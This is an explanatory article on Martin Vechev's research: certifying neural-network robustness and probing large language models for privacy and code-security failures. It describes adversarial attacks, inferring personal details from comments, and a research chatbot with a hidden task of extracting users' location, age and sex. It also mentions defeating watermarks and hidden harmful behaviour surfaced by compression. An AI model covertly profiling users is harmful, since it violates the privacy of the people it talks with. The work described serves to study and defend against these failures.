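# Martin Vechev on certified robustness of neural networks and checking language models against the EU AI Act

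## Vechev's career and the problem of proving a network robust

Martin Vechev is a Bulgarian computer scientist and full professor at ETH Zurich who works on programming languages, computer security and machine learning. In AI safety he is best known for his research group's work on certification, which means proving mathematically that no small change to a given input can change a neural network's answer. The group later studied the security and privacy of large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In 2024 it took part in COMPL-AI, a project that turns the duties in the European Union's AI Act into benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

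### Career and institutions

Vechev studied at Simon Fraser University in Canada and received his doctorate from the University of Cambridge in 2008. He worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011 and joined ETH Zurich in 2012, where he leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. The central method in the lab's work on neural networks comes from the analysis of computer programs, which reflects his background in programming languages. The papers are joint work, and the first author is often a doctoral student.

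He has also co-founded six companies. LatticeFlow sells tools for assessing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in compliance testing. Invariant Labs worked on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, until the software security company Snyk bought it in 2025. LogicStar builds agents that fix software bugs.

Vechev founded the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology (INSAIT) in Sofia. The Bulgarian government created it by decree in February 2021, in partnership with ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and committed about 85 million euros (166 million leva) over ten years. The institute belongs to Sofia University and began work in April 2022. Vechev is its scientific director and chairs its supervisory board.

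INSAIT's finances were publicly disputed in late November 2026. In a 28 November interview with Mediapool, *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026), Dobroslav Dimitrov of the technology industry body BRAIT complained of a lack of transparency and raised questions about companies abroad and national security. He also urged the state to demand an account of nearly 168 million leva of investment, according to News.bg's *СГП проверява има ли нередности с финансирането, разработки на INSAIT* (2026). The Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opened an inquiry and passed it to the police on 30 November, with two months to report. The inquiry covers the education ministry's payments to INSAIT and its control over the spending, the use of publicly funded technology, and possible risks to national security. INSAIT replied that the state had provided 28.56 million euros in five years, as Mediapool's *Колко струва INSAIT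 и какво получава България* (2026) reported. Vechev and INSAIT's executive director, Borislav Petrov, rejected the accusations in a television interview, which Fakti.bg's *INSAIT отхвърли критиките за непрозрачност* covered on 6 December. They denied that INSAIT's technology is used to set up companies. Vechev said that INSAIT had spent about 15 million euros of state money and attracted more than 65 million euros in investment and donations. Petrov, however, put the spending at 15 million leva, about 7.7 million euros, and neither man explained the difference. Under an agreement of 2 December, the state will name a member of the supervisory board and INSAIT will publish its accounts since its founding. As of 6 December, no authority had announced a finding of wrongdoing, and the prosecutors had called any conclusion premature.

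### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). These pass through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a layer's inputs are (2, 3, 1). A neuron with weights (1, 0, 2) and constant −1 computes 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3 and passes on 3. A neuron with weights (1, −1, 0) and constant 0 computes −1 and passes on 0. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

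An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network which had classified it correctly now gets it wrong. *AI2*, a 2018 paper by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues with Vechev as last author, illustrates two ways of producing one. The fast gradient sign method adds a particular pattern of noise to the picture, multiplied by a small number epsilon. With epsilon at 0.3, it led a network without special defenses to classify a picture of a 0 as a 9. The brightening attack turns every pixel above a certain brightness fully white and leaves the rest unchanged. By 2018 researchers had carried out adversarial attacks on physical objects and on networks whose internal workings they could not inspect.

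Local robustness rules such cases out. A network has this property if it gives the same label to every input in a defined region around a given input. Gehr and colleagues formalize the region as a set X of inputs, and the acceptable outputs as the set C of outputs in which one particular label has the highest score. The network N is robust on X if N(x) lies in C for every x in X.

The guarantee then depends on how the region is defined. A common choice is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than epsilon. For brightening, Gehr and colleagues use a bound δ and let every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ become brighter, up to full white. In a three-pixel image with values 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9 and a δ of 0.2, the first pixel is below the threshold of 0.8 and stays the same, while the second can take any value from 0.85 to 1 and the third any value from 0.9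 to 1. Each pixel varies independently, so the region also includes images in which light falls on one part of the digit and leaves the rest in shadow.

Local robustness has to be proved separately for each image, even for two pictures of the same digit, so researchers report the share of test images for which a proof succeeds. A network can also be robust without being accurate. If it labeled every image in the region around a picture of an 8 as a 3, it would be perfectly robust there, but wrong.

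### Why testing cannot settle the question

A region can contain far too many images to run the network on each one. Gehr and colleagues work through the example of a small black-and-white picture of an 8 with a brightening bound of 0.085. Most of its pixels cannot change, because only 84 are above the threshold. Even so, if the computer stores each brightness as a 64-bit number, the region contains more than 10^1154 different images. Checking a billion of them per second would take more than 10^1145 seconds.

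Researchers can instead use attacks, which search the region for the images most likely to cause an error. A single misclassified image disproves robustness, but if an attack finds none, the region may still contain adversarial examples that the attack was too weak to find. Certification is meant to remove this doubt by proving mathematically that local robustness holds for one input and one region.

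A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove robustness for every query. A verifier that returned "not proved" for every query would be sound but useless. In practice, a sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many true properties it can prove and how long it takes.

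A verifier can be both sound and complete. One established approach translates the network into a logical formula and passes it to a constraint solver, but the number of cases to check can grow exponentially. Each ReLU has two cases, since its input is either negative or not, so a network with n of them can have up to 2^n combinations. Gehr and colleagues observed in 2018 that these methods did not scale to larger networks, such as the convolutional ones common in image recognition. They gave up completeness but kept soundness. A "yes" from this kind of verifier is still a proof, but if it fails to prove robustness, the network may have an adversarial example in the region or the analysis may have been too coarse.

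### Abstract interpretation

They chose abstract interpretation, a method that had been used in program analysis for decades. It computes with shapes that enclose all possible values instead of with single values. The analysis encloses the inputs in a shape, carries the shape through the computation step by step, and checks the property on the final shape. The family of shapes is called the abstract domain, and the rule for carrying a shape through one step is called the abstract transformer. Each transformer must keep every value that the real computation could reach. The final shape then contains every real output, so a property that holds for every point in the shape also holds for every real output. However, the shapes usually also contain points that no real input produces, and these can make a proof fail even when the network has the property.

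Gehr and colleagues demonstrate this with an example small enough to check by hand. There are four inputs (x1, x2), namely (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the computation is a single linear step:

y1 = 2·x1 − x2  
y2 = x2

The property to prove is y1 ≥ −2. With four points, one can calculate the outputs directly, and they are (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest y1 is −1, so the property is true. The exercise is to prove it from a shape that encloses the points, because 10^1154 points would be too many to calculate one by one.

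The simplest shape is a box, which records the lowest and highest value of each variable, here 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. The lowest possible y1 is then 2·0 − 3 = −3 and the highest is 2·2 − 1 = 3. The range [−3, 3] extends below −2, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The value −3 comes from the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the four inputs. A box bounds each variable separately, so it cannot record that x2 reaches 3 only when x1 is 1.

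A zonotope can express some of this dependence. It is a convex shape, symmetric about its center, in which each variable is a fixed value plus a weighted sum of error terms, and different variables may share a term. The zonotope in the paper uses three terms e1, e2 and e3, each free to vary between −1 and 1:

x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2  
x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3

Taken one at a time, x1 and x2 have exactly the same ranges as in the box. But e1 appears in both lines. To bring x1 down to 0, e1 must be −1, and to bring x2 up to 3, e1 must be 1, so the corner (0, 3) is no longer possible. Substituting the two lines into the formula for y1 gives

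y1 = 2·(1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2) − (2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3) = 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3.

The constants and half of e1's contribution cancel. The smallest value is −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2 and the largest is 2, so the proof succeeds with no margin.

A polyhedron, which can be defined by any set of linear inequalities, fits even more tightly. One of the inequalities for these four points is x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1, which rearranges to 2·x1 − x2 ≥ −1 and gives the true lower limit of y1.

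| Shape around the four inputs | Points with whole-number coordinates inside it | Range of y1 | Proves y1 ≥ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | [−3, 3] | No |
| Zonotope | 7 | [−2, 2] | Yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | [−1, 2] | Yes |

Polyhedra are more precise than boxes, but their transformers are much slower, and the analysis must apply them for thousands of neurons. Zonotopes fall between the two in precision and speed.

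ReLU is harder to analyze than the linear step, which zonotopes pass through without any loss. In the example, y1 can be negative or positive, so the analysis splits the zonotope at y1 = 0. The non-negative part passes through unchanged, and the negative part collapses onto the line y1 = 0. A zonotope cut by a line is generally no longer a zonotope, so the analysis encloses each part in a slightly larger zonotope, and then encloses both results in a single zonotope. ReLU doesn't change y2, which is never below 1. In the final zonotope, y1 ranges from −1 to 2.

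If y1 and y2 are the scores of two labels, with ties going to the second, then one pass has proved that all four inputs, and the infinitely many other points in the starting zonotope, receive the second label, because every point of the final zonotope satisfies y2 ≥ y1. The final zonotope cannot prove that y1 ≥ 0, although this is true of every actual output because ReLU never produces a negative number. It contains negative values of y1 only because the analysis enlarged the two parts to make them zonotopes again. In a deep network, such enlargements can accumulate from layer to layer until the final shape is too loose to prove anything useful.

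## AI2 and DeepPoly, and what certification has reached since

### AI2

AI2, the verifier Gehr and colleagues built in 2018, handles a layer's ReLUs one at a time. For each one, it splits the current shape and rejoins the parts, as in the four-point example.

Rejoining the parts loses information. Suppose two neurons receive the same value v, anywhere from −2 to 2, and the analysis has so far applied ReLU to only one of them. The possible pairs (ReLU(v), v) form two line segments, one from (0, −2) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Any convex shape that contains both (0, −2) and (2, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 0), which no v produces. Two separate shapes, one for each segment, exclude that point, so AI2 can keep up to N zonotopes instead of one. When there are more than N, it merges the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centers. A larger N makes the analysis more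 precise but slower.

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. They tried six brightening bounds from 0.001 to 0.085 on each image, giving 60 properties per dataset. On the MNIST version of their largest fully connected network, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties using boxes, and none with a bound above 0.005. It proved 43 using single zonotopes and 45 using sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Reluplex, a complete verifier based on constraint solving, proved none within the one-hour limit per property, although it disproved some by finding counterexamples.

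Most of the gain thus came from replacing boxes with zonotopes. On networks of up to 600 neurons, Reluplex typically finished within minutes and proved about as much as AI2, but on a network with six layers of 200 neurons, Reluplex proved only 3 properties while AI2 proved 57. The sample was small, and the 60 results are not independent, because the region for a large brightening bound contains the regions for all smaller ones.

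The team also used AI2 to compare defenses. For 20 MNIST images, they searched for the largest perturbation size, epsilon, at which AI2 could prove that an attack called the fast gradient sign method fails. It averaged 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 after adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples that an attack finds during training. These proofs cover only changes in the single direction the attack uses.

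### DeepZ and DeepPoly

Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced the splitting and rejoining with a faster rule in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). Their verifier, DeepZ, encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines. If the input v ranges from −2 to 2, the output lies between 0.5·v and 0.5·v + 1, and a zonotope can express these bounds with one extra error term. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ verified 97% of cases at an epsilon of 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

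Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, then moved from zonotopes to a restricted kind of polyhedron. For every neuron, their verifier DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, both written in terms of earlier neurons. It also stores the lowest and highest values the neuron can take, l and u. For a ReLU with input x and output y, there are three cases:

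- If u ≤ 0, then y = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then y = x.
- If x can be negative or positive, then y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x.

DeepPoly loses precision only when x can take either sign. The lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are then both true, and together with the upper bound they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. But if every ReLU kept both lower bounds, a sum of p ReLU outputs would have 2^p possible lower bounds. DeepPoly therefore keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area, which is y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise.

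To find a neuron's lowest and highest values, DeepPoly uses back-substitution. It replaces each neuron in a bound with that neuron's own bounds, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

x3 = x1 + x2, x4 = x1 − x2  
x5 = ReLU(x3), x6 = ReLU(x4)  
x7 = x5 + x6, x8 = x5 − x6  
x9 = ReLU(x7), x10 = ReLU(x8)  
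x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, x12 = x10

The outputs x11 and x12 are the scores of two labels. The network is robust on this region if x11 is always larger than x12.

Both x3 and x4 range from −2 to 2, so the ReLU rule gives 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1. Taken alone, x5 and x6 can each reach 2, which would allow x7 to reach 4. Back-substitution gives a tighter limit:

x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

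Since x7 is never negative, x9 equals x7 and lies between 0 and 3. The same procedure puts x8 between −2 and 2, x10 between 0 and 2, x11 between 1 and 5.5, and x12 between 0 and 2.

Subtracting these last two intervals puts x11 − x12 anywhere from 1 − 2 = −1 to 5.5 − 0 = 5.5. That proves nothing, because the difference could be negative. The interval calculation combines the smallest x11 with the largest x12, although both depend on the same x10. Back-substitution works on the formulas instead:

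x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

The x10 cancels, and the difference lies between 1 and 4. It is always positive, so the network gives the same label to every input in the region.

### How much DeepPoly gained over DeepZ

On a medium-sized, fully connected MNIST network, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of images at an epsilon of 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and it was up to four times as fast. On a fully connected network that used the tanh function instead of ReLU, it proved robustness for 94% of images at an epsilon of 0.015, compared with 1% for DeepZ.

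Singh and colleagues conclude that DeepPoly is "always more precise than all three competing tools on our benchmarks". Their own results for large convolutional networks contradict this:

| Dataset and network | Epsilon | DeepZ: proved | DeepPoly: proved | DeepZ: average time | DeepPoly: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden neurons | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
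| MNIST, 34,688 hidden neurons | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 hidden neurons | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 hidden neurons | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepZ was ahead by one point in one row, tied in two, and faster in all six. That lead amounts to about one image, since the team used at most 100 images per dataset. But the team also reports that DeepZ proved robustness for slightly more images on a smaller MNIST convolutional network at epsilons up to 0.10.

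The two ReLU rules show how this can happen. For an input x between −2 and 2, DeepPoly allows any output from 0 to 0.5·x + 1, and DeepZ allows any output from 0.5·x to 0.5·x + 1. At x = −2, DeepZ allows negative outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce, and DeepPoly does not. At x = 2, DeepPoly allows an output of 0, while DeepZ requires at least 1. Neither region contains the other, so either verifier can prove robustness for an image where the other fails. DeepPoly's advantage appears mainly at larger epsilons, where proofs are harder.

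### Training networks that are easier to certify

The networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a 2018 method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev that runs abstract interpretation during training. It is an early form of certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the network's error anywhere in the region around each training image, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the images themselves.

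Adversarial training alone does not make proofs easy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used it on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 2/255, or two steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Their network correctly classified 88.67% of test images when they were unchanged and 72.41% under a strong set of attacks. Yet a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

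Later research found that boxes, the loosest option, train better networks than tighter shapes do, although Singh and colleagues had expected DeepPoly's tighter bounds to help training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the boxes' advantage to their relative smoothness and continuity. Training changes the weights in small steps, and it works best when each step changes the error limit only slightly. With DeepPoly, the limit can jump because the lower bound switches from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ x when u rises just above −l.

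However, boxes around the whole region overstate the possible error so much that training to keep them small reduces the network's accuracy. Researchers have therefore combined them with adversarial training. Balunović and Vechev worked on combining the two approaches in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020), the paper behind the method COLT. SABR, a 2023 method by Müller and colleagues from Vechev's lab, uses an attack to find a damaging point in the region and then carries only a small box around that point through the network. This no longer gives a true upper limit on the error, because the small box leaves out most of the region. A verifier must therefore check the trained network on the full region to provide a guarantee.

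Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Melis and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Training with boxes alone reached a certified accuracy of 55.99%, SABR reached 63.61%, and their own method, which adds guidance from an adversarially trained network, reached 65.08%. SABR was also more accurate on unchanged images than training with boxes alone, at 77.86% compared with 67.49%.

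In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list a seven-layer convolutional network with a slightly higher certified accuracy of 66.04% and an accuracy of 83.54% on unchanged images. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the test images, so the true share of robust images could be as high as 72.62%. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is only 35.84%. SortNet, whose design strictly limits how much a change in the input can alter the output, reaches 40.39%.

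Some of the recent progress may reflect better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) systematically tuned each method and found smaller advances than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger epsilons. SABR did best where accuracy on unchanged images mattered most, and a competing method, MTL-IBP, gave stronger guarantees.

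### Tighter bounds and complete verifiers

DeepPoly's two-input network also shows a limit on any verifier that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region. Back-substitution gave x7 ≤ 3, but the true maximum is 2. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x3 and x4 both equal 1. The true values of x5 and x6 are then also 1 and add up to 2, but the triangle for each ReLU allows values up to 1.5, and these add up to 3. The triangle is already the smallest convex region for a single ReLU, so no such verifier can rule out x7 = 3, however long it runs.

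One way past this limit is to bound several neurons together. In the example, x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1 holds for every input and gives the exact maximum of 2. Singh, Ganvir, Püschel and Vechev used this approach in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), as does the lab's later verifier, PRIMA. It can take a lot of computation, because a large network has a vast number of possible groups of neurons.

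Another way is branch-and-bound. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier picks a ReLU and treats its negative and non-negative cases as separate problems. Unlike AI2, it does not rejoin them. In the example, splitting both ReLUs gives four cases:

- If x3 and x4 are both non-negative, x7 = x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only x3 is non-negative, x7 = x3, which is at most 2.
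- If only x4 is non-negative, x7 = x4, which is at most 2.
- If both are negative, x7 = 0.

With enough splits, a verifier of this kind settles every query, so it is complete, but each split can double the number of cases. Tight bounds matter because they settle many cases early. The lab's MN-BaB (2022) combines branch-and-bound with multi-neuron bounds, and researchers have used it to measure certified accuracy.

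The annual competition VNN-COMP compares such tools. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won with 2,344.0 points. Like the other leading entries, it combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds carried through the network, the same basic idea as in DeepPoly, and computes those bounds on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe, describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software written largely by AI. No team from ETH Zurich took part.

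The competition also tests whether tools that are sound in theory are sound in practice. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on the program that produces it. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to supply a proof with each positive result.

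The competition's networks are larger than those of 2018. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change. Two others are vision transformers, which use the type of network behind LLMs to process images. The proposers had to shrink these to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

### Beyond small pixel changes

Critics can object that robustness to small pixel changes is a narrow notion of safety. A certificate at 2/255 rules out errors from faint noise on one known image. It doesn't cover the same object seen from another angle, in fog or partly hidden, and these conditions are more likely than an attacker's noise to cause failures in a car's camera system.

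One reply is to define the region differently. Singh and colleagues proved that a small MNIST network recognizes one picture of a 3 at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. A single box around all the rotated images was far too loose, so they divided the range into 220 parts of half a degree and each part into 300 steps. The proof took about eight minutes.

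In the same year, *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, made such proofs practical for many images. Their system, DeepG, samples angles and fits linear lower and upper bounds to each pixel's brightness. These bounds may fail at angles outside the sample, so DeepG calculates the largest possible violation and shifts the bounds by at least that much. In one example, the lower bound for a pixel moves from 1.07 − 0.9φ to 0.97 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. DeepPoly then checks the network on all images within the bounds.

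DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST images tested for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, compared with 7.1% for the earlier interval method. Attacks found no errors on these images, so the remaining 12.2% were neither certified nor shown to be vulnerable. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and the interval method certified none. DeepG certified only 34.0% for a combination of scaling, rotation and changes in brightness and contrast.

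These results answer part of the objection, because rotations and shifts do occur in practice. However, the results cover only flat transformations of small images, and real camera movement is harder to certify. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses images from a realistic indoor scene, and its camera movements include a shift of 0.01 millimeters and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

Another reply is that verifiers can prove properties other than local robustness. One network in the competition estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, and its estimate must move in the right direction when certain inputs change. Other tasks concern the stability of a controller for a quadrotor drone and the limits of a power grid. Engineers can write each of these requirements as a formula, but they have no comparable formula for recognizing a pedestrian in any weather.

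### Language models

Text is harder to certify, both because of scale and because the region is harder to define. A word can only be replaced with another word, not changed by a tiny amount like a pixel, and a single replacement can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) identifies this lack of a manageable region as an obstacle to verification. It adds that approximation errors build up across a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, until the bounds are too loose to be useful. Its proofs cover only the final decision-making component of guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. This makes exact results possible but leaves the rest of the network outside the proof.

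Vechev co-wrote *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* in 2021, and in 2026 Duong, Le and Nguyen presented ZonoGPT as a step toward an abstract domain for large GPT models. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes abstract interpretation as applicable only to small networks so far, and notes that most defenses for LLMs have no provable guarantees. It predicts, though, that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

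LLMs are hard to certify because of their output as well as their size. Local robustness requires the same label for every input in the region, but an LLM writes free text, and many different answers to a question can be acceptable. To prove that a model's answers are safe, someone would first have to define mathematically which answers count as safe.

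## Security and privacy research on large language models

Researchers can look for individual failures even without such a definition, and from 2023 Vechev's lab did this with LLMs already in use. Like attacks on image classifiers, these tests can prove that a failure exists but not that none remains. The results apply only to the models tested, and new models appear every few months.

Most of the work described here concerns privacy and the security of LLM-written code. The lab has also shown that attackers can defeat the watermarks that identify AI-written text, and that compressing a model can bring out harmful behavior hidden in it.

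### Inferring personal details from text and images

Earlier privacy research on LLMs focused on memorization, in which a model repeats parts of its training data word for word, sometimes including personal details. This risk is limited to what the training data contains. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can infer details that an author never stated, from text supplied by the model's user. In one example, a commuter complains about an intersection and mentions "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the author in Melbourne, because drivers there use this maneuver. Deleting the author's posts from the training data would not prevent this, since the clue is in the comment and the model needs only general knowledge to interpret it.

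To measure how often such inferences succeed, the team collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. They considered eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The researchers read the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recorded every attribute they could infer. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. They then gave the comments to nine LLMs, which guessed the same attributes.

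GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its top three guesses matched in 95.2%. Its first guess matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 2 reached 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The human readers had an advantage over the models because they could see the forums' names, some of which include a city, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

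The researchers inferred the labels, and the users never confirmed them, so 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers. It also covers only the attributes those readers could infer, on average about two of the eight per profile. The comments came from forums the team chose because they were likely to contain personal details. GPT-4 might not be as accurate at profiling a random Reddit user on all eight attributes.

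The larger change was in cost and speed. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labelers needed. People could always draw similar conclusions from a stranger's posts, but doing so for thousands of strangers was expensive. The paper cites an earlier finding that a few attributes, such as location, sex and date of birth, uniquely identify half of the US population. An attacker could compare inferred attributes with voter records to connect a pseudonymous post about mental health to a named person. But an inferred age is less precise than a date of birth, so it may only narrow the search.

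The team also built a chatbot whose visible task was to be an engaging conversation partner and whose hidden task was to find out the user's location, age and sex. Testing it on real people would have raised ethical problems, so the team used GPT-4 to play both the chatbot and the users, with instructions for the simulated users not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

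Existing protections did little to prevent the inferences. The researchers ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft, which replaced the names, places, dates, ages and numbers it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. For the five attributes that the tool covers, the effect depended on how hard the label had been for human readers:

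| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4's accuracy on original text | GPT-4's accuracy on anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool worked best on the easiest labels, where the author had often stated the detail directly. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often a name that a reader could look up, such as a local event. It was much less effective against clues in dialect or context. The last row covers at most 20 labels, so the drop there is one or two labels.

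The models rarely refused to profile people. Google's PaLM 2 models declined 10.7% of requests, Anthropic's Claude models 2.8% and Meta's Llama 2 models none. Some of Google's refusals may have been unrelated to privacy, since many of the comments in those requests were about sensitive topics such as domestic violence. The team informed all three companies and OpenAI before publication. These rates are for 2023 models, and providers may have changed their safeguards since.

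Photographs contain the same kind of clues. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested models that process both pictures and text in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*. They used images with human labels for the owner's personal attributes, and chose ones in which the clues do not come from people in the picture. For example, a photo of an empty living room could qualify if the furniture or the view suggested where the owner lives. Models with greater general capabilities inferred these attributes more accurately, so the risk can grow without anyone training a model for surveillance.

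Other researchers have since studied collections of pictures instead of single ones. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) combines a vision-language model with an LLM to compare several images from the same person. It tries to infer attributes such as health conditions and psychological traits, which a single picture may not reveal.

### Rewriting text to protect its author

The commercial tool failed because it looked for particular kinds of words, and "hook turn" is neither a name nor a place. A model that can find such clues can also help to remove them. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this with two models. One reads the text and guesses the author's attributes, and the other uses those guesses to rewrite the passages that revealed them. The first model then guesses again from the new version, and the process can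 repeat. In the Melbourne example, the second model might replace "waiting for a hook turn" with "waiting to turn", which would keep the complaint about traffic but remove the clue to the city.

The team tested the method with 13 LLMs on real and synthetic online comments. It protected privacy better than commercial anonymizers and kept the text more useful. Participants in a 50-person study consistently preferred the LLM's versions. Rewriting can replace a specific detail with a more general one, which avoids the gaps left by masking every detected name and number.

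Anonymized text still loses some meaning. For example, a person who wants advice about a particular intersection in Melbourne cannot hide the city and still get a useful answer. The protection also depends on how well the model guesses, since a stronger model, or an attacker who has the writer's other posts, may find clues that it missed. Posts can stay online for years, so a comment that was safe from the models of 2024 may not be safe from later ones. If the anonymizing model runs on a company's servers, the user also has to send the unprotected text to that company first.

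### Code that works but is not secure

The privacy studies relied on human judgment for their labels, but researchers can test the security of code by attacking the running program. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) does this for backends, the server programs behind websites and apps. Backends accept requests from strangers, so a single flaw can expose every user. The benchmark has 392 tasks. Each task is to build one of 28 applications, such as a forum or a shopping cart, in one of 14 programming frameworks across six languages. Two authors worked at LogicStar, which Vechev co-founded.

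One of the tasks is a calculator server that must return 5 if a user sends "3 + 4 - 2". A short Python solution passes the user's text to the function eval, which runs it as code. This solution passes the test, but an attacker can send a command instead of a sum, and the server will run that too. A second attack sends 10**10**10, a number with about ten billion digits, to exhaust the server's resources.

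A program counts as correct if it passes all the functional tests, and as correct and secure if, in addition, no attack succeeds. Security experts wrote the attacks, which use the program's public interface and sometimes also inspect the files it leaves behind, for instance to find badly stored passwords. Running both sets of tests on the same program matters because a program that does nothing would resist every attack.

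Vero and colleagues tested 11 models available in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, with 37% of its programs both correct and secure. 62% of o1's programs worked, the highest share of any model, but attacks succeeded against half of those. Across all models, about half of the working programs were exploitable, though for the three best models it was closer to 40%.

Such a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve and as its tasks enter their training data. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore automates benchmark construction. An LLM proposes an application, writes functional tests and looks for possible attacks. To check an attack, the LLM prepares one version of a program with the vulnerability and one without. The system accepts the attack only if it succeeds against the first and fails against the second. A new scenario costs less than four dollars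 and requires 15 minutes of human checking, compared with three hours of human work before.

The team used the system to write new attacks for the original 28 applications, then ran these and the experts' attacks on the same programs. The new attacks found flaws in more than twice as many programs, including many that had passed the experts' security tests. However, among 2,227 working programs, the new attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

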